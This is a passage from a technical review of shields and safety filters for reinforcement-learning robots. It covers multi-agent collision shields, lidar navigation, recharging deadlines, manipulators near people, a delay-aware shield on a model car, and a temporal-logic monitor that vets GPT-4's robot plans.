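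They also tested a three-dimensional quadrotor in 100 simulated tunnels, each 100 metres long with randomly placed boxes. The policy chose peak speeds of up to 5 metres per second, and the filter checked a simplified model of the drone's trajectory. The filter changed the policy's choice in 5,078 of 5,760 steps (88%), by an average of 1.13 metres per second. An older reachability-based filter intervened equally often, with an average change of 1.22 metres per second. A policy that needs correcting this often has learned little about flying safely by itself, so the filter is mostly responsible for avoiding boxes in such a test.

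### How a team multiplies the states

A shield for a team has to account for the robots' positions together, because whether one robot's move is safe depends on the others. On a map with 100 cells, four robots have 100⁴, or 10⁸, combinations of positions. If each robot can stay or move in four directions, each added robot also multiplies the number of joint actions by five.

| Robots | Position combinations | Joint actions |
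|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 4 | 100 million | 625 |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 390,625 |

These counts include combinations in which two robots share a cell, since the shield has to detect collisions. They leave out speed, and with three possible speeds for each robot, four robots would have 81 times as many states.

Learning is also harder in a team. The convergence proof for a single shielded learner doesn't apply, because each robot's surroundings change as its teammates learn. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) notes that multi-agent learning has no general convergence guarantee even without a shield. The safety proof can still hold for a team.

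### One shield for the whole team

The simplest solution is a central shield, which receives every robot's state and intended action. Suppose two robots face each other across one free cell, and each can stay or move into it. Of the four joint actions, only "both move" causes a collision, so the shield replaces that one and permits the other three.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues require the shield to change as few robots' actions as possible. If both robots try to move, the shield stops one and lets the other continue. The learning algorithm then receives a penalty for the robot whose action the shield changed.

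They tested this with pairs of agents on four grid maps. Each agent earned 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 for each valid move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The learning algorithm, CQ-learning, lets agents act independently except where it detects conflicts. After 1,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents still collided occasionally on every map, while the shielded agents never did. The table shows average rewards over ten runs and includes the region-based shields described below.

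| Map | No shield | Central shield | Region shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

The central shield improved the reward on three maps and slightly reduced it on the fourth. Raising the collision penalty was a poor substitute for the shield. With a simpler algorithm that doesn't account for the other agent, higher penalties didn't reliably prevent collisions, and on the MIT and SUNY maps the agents learned to stop trying to reach their targets.

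The central shield's limit was the size of the team. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't compute one for more than two agents on these maps.

### Shields for regions

Their second method divides the map into regions and gives each region its own shield. In the grid experiments, each region was a block of 3 by 3 cells. Each shield checks only the robots in its region, so its model doesn't have to include the whole team.

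Borders need extra care. At each step, the method works as follows:

1. Each robot's position determines which shield checks it. A robot that wants to cross a border sends a request to leave one region and a request to join the next.
2. Every shield checks the actions and requests in its region and replaces unsafe ones.
3. The robot crosses only if both shields agree. Otherwise it takes a default action, such as staying where it is.

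A robot that has asked to leave may therefore stay in its cell, so its current shield keeps other robots out of that cell until it has gone. This preserves the safety guarantee as long as the default action is always available and safe. A hovering quadrotor can wait at a border, but a quadrotor arriving at high speed needs room to brake, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair. For such machines, the model would have to include speed and a different default action, such as circling.

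Region shields also prevented every collision on the four maps, but they did worse than the central shield, particularly on the MIT map. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that agents lose time when they switch between shields. However, agents on that map needed only 1.6 more steps on average, and an agent loses one point per move, so the extra steps can't explain a loss of 36 points.

The method then handled four agents in two navigation tasks with point-like particles, using regions of 5 by 5 cells. Without a shield, the agents collided about 207 times over 20,000 training episodes in the "cross" task and about 14,419 times in the "antipodal" task. With region shields, they never collided. Rewards were similar in the first task, but the unshielded agents earned more in the second, where avoiding collisions apparently took the shielded agents more time.

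### Shields that merge and split

Region shields can make robots wait unnecessarily. Suppose two robots drive one behind the other across a border between regions. The second robot could safely enter the cell that the first is about to leave, but its shield has no information on whether the next region will admit the first robot, so the shield blocks the second.

Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start each robot with its own shield instead of using fixed borders. Each shield covers the states its robot can reach in the next k steps. When robots come close together, their shields merge into one that accounts for their joint actions, and it splits again when the robots move apart. The program recomputes shields as the groups change. In the example, the merged shield has both robots' intended moves, so it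 can let them drive on together.

In grid worlds with four agents, these shields prevented collisions during training, and the agents needed fewer steps than with region shields. Xiao and colleagues then tested 4, 8 and 12 particles in an unbounded continuous space. The particles had momentum and could accelerate in four directions, coast or brake. The table shows the average reward, with average collisions in brackets, for a task where the particles had to spread out to different targets.

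| Particles | Merging shields | Penalty for collisions | Control barrier functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −77 (0) | −84 (1.3) | −75 (0) |
| 8 | −112 (0) | −119 (10.0) | −118 (0) |
| 12 | −129 (0) | −141 (38.2) | −138 (0) |

The merging shields and the control barrier functions both eliminated collisions in these tests. Larger teams earned more reward with the shields than with the barrier functions, and Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the shields restrict the particles less. But the 9-point difference for 12 particles is about as large as the variation the paper reports for each method, so the advantage is uncertain.

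Merging doesn't remove the scaling problem, because the shields combine into a central shield if every robot gathers in one place. The limited look-ahead reduces the computation this shield needs, but it weakens the guarantee. Xiao and colleagues present a proof of safety at every step, but the game they solve only requires the robots to avoid violations for k steps. After those steps, the robots could be in a trap like (0, 2) in the corridor, where the next shield would have no safe action. A look-ahead of two steps is enough to detect that trap, but faster or heavier robots need a longer one.

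These tests also gave the shields the correct dynamics. In a further experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed the brake action and used a neural network to predict the particles' motion. The reported safety rate stayed above 90% with up to eight particles, and it fell less than it did for learners with only a collision penalty. However, the rate appears to measure the share of steps without a collision, in which case 90% would mean a collision in one step out of ten. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the learned model could undermine the guarantee.

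### Deciding in advance who may do what

Robots don't need to exchange messages if their shields rule out conflicts before the robots start. In the example with one free cell, each robot needs its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of choices from the two lists must be safe. The first robot's list can contain "stay" and "move" if the second robot's contains only "stay". This excludes one of the three safe joint actions, because the second robot may not enter the cell even when the first one stays. Allowing the first robot to enter only on even steps and the second only on odd steps could reduce this disadvantage, but the robots would then need synchronized clocks.

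Könighofer and colleagues note that most verification problems become undecidable in distributed systems, but they cite approaches that researchers have still developed, including a 2022 method by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis for decentralizing shields. Splitting a central shield into separate lists can remove the need for messages, but it still requires computing the central shield first.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) avoids this by computing a separate shield for each agent from the start. Its main example is a line of ten cars, where a learner controls all but the front car. Once a second, each car brakes, coasts or accelerates, changing its speed by at most 2 metres per second. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

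For most of the cars, no shield can guarantee a safe gap in front without an assumption about the car behind. A car can't prevent the one behind from hitting it, and once damaged it can no longer guarantee its own gap. Brorholt and colleagues therefore base each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind won't hit it, which that car's own shield guarantees. The rearmost car needs no such assumption because no car is behind it. Its guarantee supports that of the car ahead, and so on up the line.

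Brorholt and colleagues put the agents in a fixed order and let each one rely only on those before it, so the first has to stay safe without relying on the others, while the last may rely on all of them. The order prevents circular reasoning. If the shields of two robots at a crossing were each built on the assumption that the other robot would give way, both shields could let their robots enter, and the robots would collide.

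This made the computation much faster. With three cars, two of them controlled, a central shield for the full range of gaps, up to 200 metres, was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the maximum gap was reduced to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the compositional version took 3 seconds. With ten cars and the full range, the compositional method took 6.5 seconds to compute one shield, which all nine controlled cars could use because they face the same problem.

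Brorholt and colleagues used the same structure for training. Each car's observations depend on the cars ahead but not on those behind, so they trained the cars one at a time from front to back. The goal was to keep the gaps small. Random actions gave a total penalty of 71,871 over a 100-second episode, or an average gap of about 80 metres. Training one car at a time reduced the penalty to 26,435, or about 29 metres. A single learner controlling all nine cars hardly improved on random actions, probably because it had too many joint states and actions to explore. The shielded policies had no safety violations during evaluation.

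The method requires someone to find suitable guarantees and a suitable order. Brorholt and colleagues call this "an art" and leave its automation to future work. Drones that meet from all directions lack the natural order of a line of cars. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is based on such pairs of assumptions and guarantees, which are also known as contracts.

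### When two safe choices conflict

In each scheme, a different rule decides which of two robots has to give way.

| Scheme | Communication while running | Who gives way | Guarantee if the model is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | all states and intended actions | as few robots as possible | full |
| Region shields | states, actions and border requests | at a border, the robot whose request is refused | full, if the default action is always safe |
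| Merging shields | positions for grouping, then states and actions within each group | whichever robots the shield's safe joint action holds back | only up to the look-ahead |
| Compositional shields | none, but each robot must observe the relevant neighbours | in the line of cars, the car behind | full |

When two robots are about to enter the same free cell, stopping either one changes a single action, so a rule to change as few actions as possible doesn't determine which should stop. A designer can break the tie by assigning a penalty to each correction. If the penalty is 5 for stopping a loaded robot and 1 for stopping an empty one, the empty robot waits. Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues proposed minimum-cost shields for multi-agent systems in 2019. Brorholt and colleagues describe an early enforcement method, apparently this one, as limited to deterministic environments and rules that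 directly list the valid actions. The method overrides forbidden actions but doesn't calculate where a permitted action might lead, so it wouldn't keep robots out of a trap such as (0, 2) unless the designer had already forbidden the actions leading into it.

Brorholt and colleagues review another option, in which nearby robots exchange planned trajectories and the lower-priority robot has to resolve any conflict. If it can't, it may disturb a higher-priority robot. The method requires immediate communication and predictable motion, so it is risky for drones in gusty wind or with an unreliable radio link.

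A full safety guarantee doesn't ensure that robots reach their goals. Two robots that need to swap places in a narrow corridor can wait for each other forever without breaking a safety rule, and with fixed costs the same robot may always have to wait. Preventing this requires another rule, such as a limit on how long one robot may block another. That limit can be written as a safety specification, but its automaton has to count every robot's waiting time, which again multiplies the number of states.

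## Simulated mobile robots and manipulators

A wheeled robot in an unfamiliar building often has no map to divide into cells. It relies on lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in a fixed set of directions. The lidar readings and the robot's speed and turning commands are all real numbers, which a designer would have to round by hand to use the shields described so far. A more expressive logic removes much of that work for wheeled robots, but robot arms remain difficult.

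### Rules about real numbers

LTL modulo theories extends LTL with comparisons between numbers, such as "the next move is no longer than the free distance ahead". *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) computes shields from such formulas by first translating them into ordinary LTL, which keeps the safety game finite.

Suppose a robot measures a free distance of l metres and then moves forward by a metres, where a is between 0 and 0.5. It has two rules:

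G(a ≤ l)

G(l < 1 → X(a ≤ 0.2))

The second rule makes the robot move slowly one step after an obstacle comes within a metre. The rules contain the comparisons l < 1, a ≤ l and a ≤ 0.2. The translation groups readings of l by the combinations of true and false comparisons that the robot can still produce by choosing a. For any reading between 0.2 and 0.5, for example, the robot can make both a ≤ l and a ≤ 0.2 true, only a ≤ l, or neither. Five groups cover every reading, so the environment has five moves in the game instead of infinitely many.

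While the robot runs, the shield translates the permitted combinations back into numbers. Suppose the last reading was 0.8, the new one is 0.6, and the policy proposes a move of 0.4, but the permitted moves range from 0 to 0.2. A solver, which finds numbers that meet a set of conditions, may return any move in this range, including 0. An optimizer can return 0.2, the permitted move closest to the proposal.

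Rodríguez and colleagues can build the shield from the whole winning region or from a single winning strategy. A single strategy is faster to compute but makes the shield intervene more often. For example, if the strategy happens to keep every move at 0.2 or less, the shield will replace a move of 0.4 even in an empty hall.

### Navigation without a map

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) used this logic for a simulated wheeled robot. The robot has 23 lidar beams about 15 degrees apart, and at each step it turns and then moves forward or backward. They trained the policies with PPO and added the shield only for testing, so the experiment provides no evidence about shielded learning.

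For each beam in front of the robot, the rule for moving forward is

l |cos θ| ≤ W/2 → a + H < l |sin θ|.

Here l is the reading, θ is the beam's angle from the robot's left side after the turn, W is the robot's width, a is the length of the move, and H accounts for the distance from the scanner to the robot's front. Suppose W is 0.4 metres, H is 0.2 metres, and a beam 10 degrees left of straight ahead measures 0.8 metres. The obstacle is 0.14 metres to the side, which puts it in the robot's path. It is 0.79 metres ahead, so the robot may move less than 0.59 metres. If the robot first turns 10 degrees to the right, the obstacle is 0.27 metres to the side and no longer limits the move. Separate rules prevent the robot from hitting something while it turns.

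These rules check only the next step. That wasn't enough for the corridor robot at (2, 1), but it is enough here because the simulated robot has no momentum and can stop at any step. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the shield would make a robot with momentum brake in time.

A robot that only has to avoid collisions may move back and forth in front of an obstacle until its time runs out. Kim and colleagues therefore added a rule against repeating an action in the same position within a set number of steps. The shield stores recent positions and actions, rounded to cells. Standing still also counts as an action, so the robot can't use it as a permanent fallback. The designer therefore has to check that some permitted action always remains.

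For formulas that refer to earlier values, such a check may never finish. Kim and colleagues prove that it always finishes if the current state and action exactly determine the relevant next values. Wheel slip would violate this assumption.

Testing can't replace the check, because it can miss failures. With three action cells and a memory of 100 steps, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 action cells and the same memory, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but the check showed that it could. However, the check may reject usable rules, because it includes states the robot might never reach.

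When the shield blocks an action, the optimizer searches for a safe action with the most similar turn. If the optimizer exceeds its time limit, the shield uses the solver's answer. The optimizer ignores distance when comparing actions, so it rates safe steps of 0.1 metres and 0.5 metres equally if they have the same turn.

The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its target, followed by the share that ended in a collision. Each figure is based on 500 runs.

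| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both rules, with optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, A | 87%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 0% |
| Fully trained, B | 88%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 90%, 0% |
| Partly trained, A | 77%, 1% | 76%, 0% | 79%, 0% | 80%, 0% |
| Partly trained, B | 85%, 4% | 85%, 0% | 87%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| Without lidar | 22%, 78% | 40%, 0% | 47%, 1% | 69%, 1% |

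The last policy is the same as the first fully trained one, except that it receives no lidar readings. The shield still had lidar, so it did all the obstacle avoidance. The loop rule and the optimizer helped this policy most, raising its success rate from 40% to 69%. The other policies gained two to five percentage points, which is about as large as the variation between random seeds.

Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the lidar missed. At a distance of one metre, neighbouring beams are about 26 centimetres apart, so a table leg can fit between them undetected. More beams would help, but a better solver wouldn't, because the proof covers only what the beams measure.

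Constrained training did not remove the need for the shield. Kim and colleagues trained five policies with a version of PPO that adjusts the collision penalty during learning. They describe these policies as a marginal improvement over ordinary PPO, but the policies collided in 5% to 9% of runs, compared with 3% for the fully trained policies in the table.

They also tested four agents that had to cross a simulated open space, called Particle World, while keeping a minimum distance from each other. The shield raised the success rate from 53–66% to 93–97% and reduced violations from 35–49% to zero. The unshielded agents had never trained to avoid each other, so this shows that the shield can handle avoidance without help from the policy, but not how it compares with agents that have learned to keep their distance.

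### Running the shield only where the policy may fail

Kim and colleagues don't report how often their shield intervened. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports this for a simpler environment, also called Particle World, in which one agent with four distance sensors moves among obstacles. The shield changed between 5.3% and 11.0% of the actions of five trained policies. In most steps, it used computing time only to confirm that the proposed action was safe.

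A policy that seems safe in tests may still need its shield. The five policies had no collisions in 100 test runs, but a verifier, a program that can prove statements about every input to a neural network, found inputs for which each of them would choose an unsafe action. In a separate measurement without a shield, they had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%, low enough that a test of 100 runs will often show no collisions.

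Corsi and colleagues instead use the verifier to find out where the shield is unnecessary:

1. A program splits the space of possible inputs into regions and tests sample inputs from each. It provisionally marks a region as safe if it finds no unsafe action there.
2. The verifier checks every input in the provisionally safe regions. If it finds an unsafe action, it marks the region as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 per policy in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which leads to unnecessary calls but doesn't reduce safety.

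While the robot runs, it calls the shield only when the current input lies in an unsafe region. In Particle World, this happened in 29% to 45% of decisions, so the method avoided more than half the calls for every policy. Corsi and colleagues also tested five policies on navigation without a map, where the method avoided 97% to 99% of the calls for three policies but only 38% and 47% for the other two.

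The largest savings came with a weaker guarantee. For the navigation task, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time and relied on the sampled inputs, so the regions without a shield were only probably safe. The robot's seven lidar beams were 30 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about half a metre at a distance of one metre. Even in Particle World, the verifier typically counted a violation only if the network scored the unsafe action highest by a given margin, so a region could pass even if an unsafe action scored highest by less than that margin somewhere in it.

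The method also lacks a major advantage of ordinary shields, whose proofs hold for every policy. The verifier's result applies to only one network and took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours to compute in Particle World. If the robot keeps learning, its network changes and the regions must be recomputed.

### Deadlines for recharging

A robot that learns for hours has to recharge on time. Yüksel and colleagues write such requirements in signal temporal logic, which attaches time limits to the temporal operators. Their first task is

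G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger 1 or charger 2),

where F means "at some point". At every step from 0 to 210, the robot must be at most 90 steps away from its next visit to a charger. The chargers move along roads, and the robot observes their current positions and velocities but not their future routes.

This is a safety specification, so an automaton could enforce it by counting the steps since the last visit. However, the count multiplies the number of states. With a grid of 20 by 20 cells and two chargers on roads of 20 cells each, the game would have 400 × 20 × 20 × 90 = 14.4 million states, even without recording which way the chargers are moving.

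Yüksel and colleagues avoid the grid by using a control barrier function that measures spare time. For one charger, it is

b = τ − (D + cτ)/(u − w),

where τ is the time left, D is the distance to the charger, c is the charger's top speed, u is the robot's top speed, and w is the strongest disturbance. The fraction is the travel time if the charger moves directly away from the robot until the deadline. Suppose D is 30, c is 0.2, u is 1 and w is 0.1. With 90 steps left, the robot has about 37 steps to spare. If it stays 30 units from the charger, its spare time runs out when about 43 steps remain.

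At each step, the filter adds the smallest correction to the policy's velocity that keeps b from falling too fast. The robot can therefore explore freely at first but must head for the charger as the deadline approaches. When there are several targets, the method first finds an order in which the robot can reach them all on time, then gives priority to the most urgent deadline.

The robot met the recharging requirement in 99.56% of cases during learning. In a second task, it had to reach two moving targets within set periods, stay at each for 10 steps, and visit a charger at least every 110 steps. It did so in 95.2% of cases. The filtered learners earned less reward than an unfiltered one because they had to leave the area where they earned it.

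In most failures, the robot arrived late. The filter may relax its condition when the robot can't move fast enough, so the requirement is less strict than the paper's term "hard constraint" suggests. A theorem bounds the delay based on how much the filter relaxes the condition. But the filter sets that amount while the robot runs, so the designer has no fixed limit in advance.

All the tests simulated a point that can immediately move in any direction. A wheeled robot may have to turn first, and Yüksel and colleagues leave a full analysis of such robots to later work.

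### Why arms are hard to abstract

An arm with six joints has six angles and six rotation speeds, so its state is described by twelve numbers, like a quadrotor's. A small error in a joint's angle causes a larger position error farther along the arm. If a designer divides the shoulder's range into intervals of one degree, the hand of an arm one metre long can be anywhere along an arc of 1.7 centimetres within each interval. Six joints with 360 intervals each have about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations, even without the speeds.

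The position of the hand isn't enough to determine whether the arm is safe, because the elbow might be about to hit a shelf. A shelf is a simple box in the room, but the joint angles at which some part of the arm touches it form a complicated shape. Many cells in a grid of joint angles will contain both safe and unsafe positions, and a cautious abstraction has to treat all of those cells as unsafe.

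A safety rule for a drone can usually treat any contact as a failure, but an arm has to touch things to do its job. Its rule must use force to distinguish a normal grasp from a dangerous push. Suppose the force on a fingertip rises to 100 newtons as the fingertip presses one centimetre into a surface. A cell one centimetre wide then covers everything from a light touch to a push equal to the weight of ten kilograms. Friction adds uncertainty because the same movement may leave a cup in the gripper or let it slip.

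A shield for an arm is more practical if it checks task steps, such as "pick up the cup" or "place the knife on the tray". If three objects can each be in one of four places, and the gripper can hold at most one of them, there are only 112 arrangements. An automaton can record whether the knife's cover is on and forbid the arm to hand over the knife until the cover is on. A conventional controller handles the movement between steps, as it does between a drone's waypoints, and has to keep the arm from hitting a person on the way to the tray.

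### Arms near people

Some safety filters check the movement itself and can use reachable sets instead of a grid, as the filter for the quadrotor's thrust does. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built such a filter for a simulated arm on a desk, next to a simulated person doing a task. They call it a safety shield, although it has no automaton. A fail-safe planner replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, so the arm stops before it could collide with the person.

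The learner may propose any action, and the filter keeps checking the action while the arm carries it out. This gives the arm more freedom than a single check at the start would. Suppose a person's hand can move at 2 metres per second and the learner picks a new action every half second. If the filter checked only when the learner picked an action, it would have to allow for one metre of hand movement before the next check, plus the hand's movement while the arm stops. With a check every hundredth of a second, the one-metre allowance shrinks to two centimetres.

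The guarantee is that the arm will stop in time, so a person can still bump into a stationary arm. It also doesn't cover rules about the order of task steps. For the knife, an engineer would need both a task-level shield and a filter for the arm's movements.

### Temporal logic for learned robot policies

Automaton-based shields for simulated arms appear to be rare, even in research from 2025 and 2026. Much recent work on robot learning uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. According to *Logic-VLA* (2026), control barrier functions and predictive control filter these models' outputs, while temporal-logic methods enforce safety during symbolic planning.

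*Logic-VLA* gives the model a temporal logic formula as an additional input. It trains the model first on demonstrations that satisfy the formula, then on pairs of trajectories in which only one satisfies it. This can make the model more likely to satisfy the formula, but nothing blocks an action that violates it. *SafeManip* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether manipulation policies satisfy temporal safety requirements, but it isn't designed to prevent violations.

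*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) comes closer to a shield because it runs an automaton alongside the policy. The policy proposes several short sequences of actions, and another model predicts how each would change the automaton's state. The controller picks the sequence with the highest expected progress towards completing the task:

U(A) = Σ P(q′ | A) v(q′),

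where A is the sequence, q′ is a possible next state of the automaton, and v(q′) is that state's value.

Ranking sequences this way does not block unsafe ones. For example, a sequence with an 80% chance of reaching a state with value 0.9 and a 20% chance of reaching an error state with value 0 scores 0.72. The controller would choose it over a sequence that is certain to stay in a safe state with value 0.5. An optional step can refine the chosen sequence to satisfy a separate safety constraint, whereas a classical shield would have removed the risky sequence before the ranking.

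## Demonstrations on physical robots

A physical robot can use a shield while it learns, or only afterwards, when it runs a fixed policy trained in simulation. Learning on the robot is the harder test because an untrained policy proposes many bad actions and reaches states that a trained one would rarely visit, so a gap in the abstraction has more chances to cause an accident. A trained policy may avoid unsafe actions by itself, in which case the shield rarely has to intervene. The safety proof covers both cases, but a few drives with a trained policy are no evidence that the same robot could have learned safely.

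Shielding has only recently been tested on physical robots. In November 2025, Könighofer and colleagues described its recent applications in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps. Their own demonstrations use grid worlds, as do those of Pranger and Könighofer. *Follow the STARs* (2025) presents a graphical interface through which a user can add new rules for a learned policy. Its FactoryBot benchmark represents a factory as a randomly generated grid of size 5 to 13.

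### A model car on a slow network

In *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification*, Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali (2023) put a temporal-logic shield on a one-tenth-scale racing car (F1/10). The car had to follow a second car indoors as quickly as possible while always staying at least 0.2 metres behind it. The following car sent its laser scans over WiFi to a server, which estimated the distance to the leader and sent back a command. Each command was therefore based on an old scan, and the leader might have braked since.

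The shield runs on the car and checks each command when it arrives. Every command includes the timestamp of the scan it is based on, so the shield can calculate how old the scan is.

Narasimhan and colleagues start from an ordinary MDP without delay. Its states are ranges of distance between the cars, its actions are ranges of speed for the follower, and the leader may drive at any speed within assumed limits. They then expand each state to contain

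- the last distance for which the server has sent an answer,
- the commands the car has carried out since then,
- the current delay, in steps.

If no command arrives during a step, the delay grows by one. If a command arrives, the delay drops to zero when the command is based on the current scan, and stays the same or shrinks when it is based on an older one. The model gives each change a probability that depends on the current delay, and it sets a maximum delay.

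Suppose a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the delay is two steps, and the last known distance is 1.5 metres. Since then, the follower has driven at 2 metres per second and the leader at between 0 and 1. The follower has covered 0.4 metres and the leader at most 0.2, so the cars are now between 1.1 and 1.3 metres apart. The shield evaluates the next command at every possible distance, weighted by probability. The delayed safety game in CARLA used a fixed delay and guarded against the worst case.

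The lists of pending commands make the model grow quickly. In a simulated version of the task, the number of states rose from 484 without delay to 75,504 with a varying delay of up to three steps. These figures fit a car with five possible actions, for which there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 possible lists.

The construction can miss a brief violation because it marks a state as unsafe only if the last known distance is too short. When the result of a newer scan arrives after a delay, the model jumps to the new distance and adds up the probabilities of everything that could have happened in between, including violations. If the cars came within 0.15 metres of each other for one step and then separated, the model might never mark a state as unsafe. A designer can fix this by making every unsafe state permanent in the original MDP, so that a car that has come too close never counts as safe again.

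### From one command to a whole drive

A threshold on each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, as the four-step chain showed earlier. Narasimhan and colleagues address this with two numbers. The first, ε, is an ordinary threshold for a single command, stated as a minimum probability of staying safe instead of a maximum risk. The second, δ, is the probability that the whole run follows the rule, and the designer chooses this one.

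A program then searches for ε. It starts at 0, calculates how safe the given policy would be behind that shield, and raises ε in small steps until the result reaches δ. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the search succeeds as long as δ isn't higher than the safest possible policy can achieve.

Suppose δ is 0.9 in the four-step chain, where each B carries a risk of 0.1. For a policy that takes B once, the search stops at ε = 0 and the shield blocks nothing, because the policy is already safe enough. A policy that takes B every time has a safety probability of only 0.66. Raising ε to 0.9 doesn't help, because after each B the agent could still switch to A. Above 0.9, the shield blocks B altogether and the safety probability becomes 1, so no value of ε gives a safety probability between 0.66 and 1.

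This search depends on the policy, so it would have to be repeated whenever a learning robot's policy changed. For a human driver, whose policy nobody can write down, Narasimhan and colleagues assume the worst policy that the shield permits. This version would also work for a learning robot, but it is more restrictive. In the chain, it forbids B even to an agent that would have taken B only once. Heck and colleagues proved that this kind of loss is unavoidable.

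For the physical car, the researchers set ε itself to 0.95, so the figure applies to each command separately and isn't the probability that a whole drive stays safe.

### What the car did

Narasimhan and colleagues recorded the delays on their WiFi link in several runs and sorted them into three 100-millisecond bins. They built one shield from the measured probabilities and another that always assumes the longest delay.

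The car broke the 0.2-metre rule without a shield but kept it in the recorded drives with either shield. The shields overrode commands mainly when the car was close to the leader, and the one that assumes the longest delay stopped intervening beyond about 2.25 metres. Longer delays also made the car follow less closely, with an average distance of less than 1.25 metres during the first 10 seconds, when the delay was under 100 milliseconds. The car dropped back to around 1.5 metres when the delay reached about 200 milliseconds.

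The shield with measured probabilities let the car follow more closely, because it could use a fresh scan when one was available. Narasimhan and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but they don't give the number of drives. If the test compared distances recorded moment by moment within a few drives, it overstates the evidence, because two distances measured a tenth of a second apart are almost the same observation.

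The missing number also makes it impossible to calculate an upper limit on the violation rate. The unshielded drive still shows that the delay was dangerous and that the task was not safe without the shield. The test also used real laser scans and a real network, so it covered much of what the CARLA simulations left out.

In the experiment, the server sent time-optimal commands from a conventional controller, and no learning took place on the car. The paper's learned policies ran only in simulation: a table-based Q-learner in an 8-by-8 grid and a pretrained agent in the car-following task. By contrast, a neural network steered the small truck in the Virginia Tech thesis.

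The rule itself needs no memory, so the only memory in this shield is the list of pending commands.

### Two arms and a hot dog

*A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (Li, Serlin and colleagues, 2019) used much more complex automata, but enforced the safety rules with a different mechanism. A Jaco arm had to turn on a grill, cook a sausage, put it in a bun, add ketchup and turn the grill off. A Baxter robot then served the hot dog only when it was ready and a customer was present. The cooking automaton has 22 states and 43 transitions, and the serving automaton has 8 states and 22 transitions.

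The policy receives the automaton's current state and the positions of the objects, and it earns more reward the closer it comes to triggering the automaton's next transition. For example, an arm that is supposed to pick up the sausage earns reward for approaching it. Once the arm holds the sausage, it earns reward for approaching the grill.

Some transitions lead to trap states, from which the arm can no longer complete the task as specified. Li and colleagues turn the conditions for entering a trap state into constraints for a control barrier function, h. This function is positive while the arm is clear of the forbidden condition, and the filter lets it shrink by at most a fixed fraction α per step. For example, if h is the hand's distance from the grill's danger zone and α is 0.1, a hand 20 centimetres away must still be at least 18 centimetres away after the next step.

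The automaton gives the barrier function memory. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that may enter region C only after visiting region A or B. The filter keeps the robot out of C at first, then drops that constraint when the robot visits A and the automaton changes state. The filter doesn't solve a safety game, which is hardly necessary with this model because the simulated hand, like the wheeled robot of Kim and colleagues, has no momentum and can stop at any step.

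By default, the filter guards only against whichever forbidden condition is closest to coming true. In the example with regions, it keeps the robot out of either C or an obstacle, whichever is nearer. Li and colleagues note that it could enforce all the constraints at once, which would prevent violations more reliably but might restrict the robot too much.

The policies trained entirely in a simulator, for six hours on cooking and three on serving, and then ran on the physical arms. The transfer was easy because the policy outputs only a path for the hand, which the robot's own controllers follow. For the same reason, the guarantee covers the hand but not the elbow or the rest of the arm.

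The arms also had a lot of help with perception. A motion-capture system, in which fixed cameras track objects, located the plates, the grill and the ketchup. The system inferred the sausage's position from the objects around it instead of tracking it. A separate camera detected whether a hot dog was ready.

Most of the measurements come from the simulator. With the filter on, the lowest value of h stayed above zero during training, so the simulated arms never broke a constraint, whereas they did without the filter. The filter also noticeably improved the success rate of the final policies, which Li and colleagues measured over 30 trials each, with the plates and the ketchup in random positions. They don't state that these trials took place on the physical arms. Their hardware evidence is an example run and a video, which show that the parts work together but give no failure rate. The comparison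 with unfiltered learning took place only in simulation.

### A monitor for a language model's plans

In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), an automaton blocks actions that violate safety constraints, but the robot doesn't learn. GPT-4 plans the robot's actions one at a time and isn't trained for the task. A person writes the constraints in English, a language model translates them into linear temporal logic (LTL), someone who can read LTL checks the formulas, and a program turns them into the automaton.

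Suppose GPT-4 proposes walking to the bathroom, but a constraint requires the robot to enter the living room first. The monitor advances the automaton by one step, finds the violation and removes the action. It then prompts GPT-4 for another action and includes an explanation of the violation. Without the explanation, GPT-4 would probably propose the same action or a similar one, because its input would be unchanged. The monitor is similar to a post-posed shield, except that the planner chooses the replacement action.

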